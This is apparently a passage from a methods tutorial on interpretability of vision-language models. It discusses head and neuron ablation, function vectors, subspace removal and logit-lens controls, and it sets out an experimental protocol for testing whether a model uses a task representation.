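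Scrambling the letters in the demonstration texts served as a cross-check because it left nothing to learn from the pairing. Removing the learning heads then made almost no difference, but removing the recognition heads still severely reduced performance.

These results show that the model relies on the heads that make the label words more likely, but not that it relies on a representation of "hateful". A researcher could test how the two are connected in a vision-language model by removing the recognition heads and repeating the logit-lens readout. If "yes" and "no" fade from the readout while the Deep words stay, different heads probably supply the concept.

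*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* locates attention heads in vision-language models. Its prompts contain four demonstrations, each naming an object and another object related to it in a certain way, such as the one above it. In the comparison prompts, each demonstration follows a different relation, so they imply no single task. The researchers ranked the heads as Todd and colleagues did, but used these mixed prompts instead of shuffled labels. Only a few heads, mainly in the middle layers, had a strong effect.

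Adding the combined output of the ten best heads to a prompt without demonstrations worked about as well as giving four demonstrations. With objects that hadn't appeared before, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 23.3 percent with the added vector and 21.3 percent with demonstrations. OpenFlamingo scored 11 and 9.4 percent, respectively. Further training raised Qwen3-VL's score to 72.2 percent, but that is weak evidence about in-context learning because the training used 1,000 labelled examples.

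The important heads are in different layers in different models. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds them in the early to middle layers of LLaVA and the middle to late layers of InternVL. Researchers therefore have to locate them separately in each model. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports that specialised heads are sparse in every model family it tests, but that their number and distribution differ between families.

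Removing any heads from an important layer may do damage, so the control should remove random heads from the same layers. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) includes such a control. It also compares two ways of removing a head, replacing its output either with zeros or with another head's output. Zeros can push the model into a state it never normally enters, so a result that holds under both methods is more convincing.

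### Masking neurons and reading again

The most direct way to connect a readout to behaviour is to remove a component and check how both change. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, did this with neurons, the individual units inside the feed-forward networks. They first found the attention heads that mattered most for a task, then ranked neurons by how much each neuron's contribution to the right answer fell when those heads were disrupted.

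Masking the top 1 percent of neurons cut accuracy on image questions by 27.3 percent in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 36.5 percent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, relative to each model's normal score. Masking the same number of random neurons cut accuracy by 0.9 and 2.5 percent, respectively.

Wang and colleagues also decoded the feed-forward outputs before and after masking and calculated how far each word's logit fell. In one LLaVA example, neurons used only for answering questions mainly supported generic words, while neurons also used for image-to-text retrieval supported more specific words that matched the picture.

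The loss of accuracy is stronger evidence than the change in the readout. The neurons were selected partly because their outputs pointed towards the right answer in the unembedding matrix, so masking them was bound to lower that answer's logit. The loss of accuracy, however, appeared on images that weren't used for selection. None of these tasks used demonstrations, but the same method would suit tasks that do. A researcher could choose neurons by their effect on the logit for "hateful", mask them, and see whether the model's "yes" and "no" answers become less accurate on new memes.

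### Removing a few dimensions

A model may also rely on something too small to notice in the whole hidden state. In *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?*, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) gave the 3-billion-parameter model Ministral 3 nine images from three classes, labelled with the invented words "Rud", "Baz" and "Gip", and asked it to label a tenth image. The model was right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

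They then compared the hidden states at the colon before each label and assigned the query to the class whose examples had the most similar states on average. This worked little better than guessing when they used the whole state. After they trained a projection that kept only the relevant directions, accuracy reached about 90 percent at layer 16. The information occupied around 10 of the state's 3,072 dimensions.

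Removing the 15 most important dimensions at that layer lowered the model's accuracy by 12.9 points, while removing 128 random ones lowered it by 1.9. Doubling the strength of the 15 dimensions raised accuracy by 3.9 points. The model therefore uses these dimensions but doesn't depend on them entirely, since accuracy stayed near 70 percent without them. The random dimensions probably contain less of the hidden state's variation than the chosen ones, so a fairer control would remove an equal amount of variation.

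These dimensions seem to represent what the images look like rather than the rule that connects them to labels, since randomizing the example labels had almost no effect on how the dimensions formed. In tasks where the model judges whether two inputs match, removing a larger version of the same subspace raised accuracy by 3.0 to 6.5 points on three of four benchmarks. The query's visual similarity to the examples had apparently interfered with the model's judgments. Ablation results therefore apply only to the kind of task tested.

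The experiment gives two reasons for caution when using the logit lens. First, a hidden state can carry information that decides the answer even when the state as a whole looks uninformative. Second, a model can do well with invented labels by comparing images, so it could label the "foo" and "bar" memes accurately without the word "hateful" appearing in the readout at any layer.

### A protocol for naming materials

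The following plan applies these tests to a new task. Each demonstration has a photograph, the name of one object in it (such as "chair"), and the object's material (such as "wood"). The photographs that Veikherman and colleagues used are labelled for both colour and material, so the same images can also demonstrate a colour task.

Before running the experiment, the researcher writes down what it should show: "With four examples, the model represents the material-naming task at the last position by the middle layers, and uses that representation to answer." The claims that the task is readable, that the demonstrations cause the reading, and that the model uses the representation need separate tests, because any one of them can be false while the others are true.

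The Task words might be "material", "substance" and "fabric", and the Control words "color", "shade" and "hue", provided they pass the usual token checks. The researcher decodes the last token at every layer and trains a probe on it to tell the two tasks apart. A probe on the demonstration labels would be useless because labels like "wood" and "brown" already reveal the task.

Every query appears once after material examples and once after colour examples, with the same images in the same order. The researcher sorts the answers by string matching. For a brown wooden chair after material examples, "wood" is correct, "metal" is the right task with the wrong answer, and "brown" is the wrong task. Comparing the readouts across these groups gives initial evidence of whether the model uses what they show. If the Task words are equally high before "wood" and "brown", the readout does not predict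 which task the model performs.

In the causal test, the researcher takes the hidden state at the last position of a material prompt, whose query is a green glass vase, and patches it into a colour prompt, whose query is a brown wooden chair. The model's answer then shows what information the patched state carried.

| Answer after patching | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| wood | The state carried the task, and later layers applied it to the chair |
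| glass | The state already carried the vase's answer |
| brown | The state did not change the task |
| Anything else | The patch may have disrupted the model |

The researcher repeats this at every layer. As a control, the researcher should also patch in a state from a colour prompt about the vase, which should not produce "wood".

Patching moves the whole hidden state, so it can't show that the part visible in the readout is what matters. A narrower test removes only that part. For a model with RMSNorm, the relevant direction is

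$$u \propto g \odot (\bar w_{\text{Task}} - \bar w_{\text{Control}})$$

where $\bar w$ is the average of a list's unembedding weights, $g$ is the gain of the final normalisation, and $u$ has length 1. Replacing $h$ with $h - (h \cdot u)\,u$ gives the two lists the same average logit, so the lens no longer favours either. The researcher does this from the onset layer to the end of the middle layers, since a later layer could otherwise restore what an earlier removal took out. Removing random directions that account for the same amount of variation provides the control. If the model now answers "brown" more often after material examples, it was using what the lens displayed.

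A report of these experiments should give the exact model version, the prompts, both word lists, and the number of queries. With 400 queries and accuracy near 70 percent, the margin of error is about plus or minus 4.5 points, so a one-point gain could easily be chance. The report should also show the Task and Control curves with the total anchor probability, the three types of answer for each task, and the patching results at every layer, including layers where patching had no effect. Each intervention's results should appear beside those of its control. If two experiments use different test sets, each needs its own baseline.

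Suppose the Task words overtake the Control words at layer 15. Patching at that layer produces the chair's material on 58 percent of queries, compared with 3 percent for the control, but removing the direction $u$ changes only 2 percent of the answers, the same as removing a random direction. The researcher can then report that the last position carries the task by layer 15 and that later layers can use it. The word "material" in the readout would indicate that the task is present, but the model would not be relying on $u$ to perform it.
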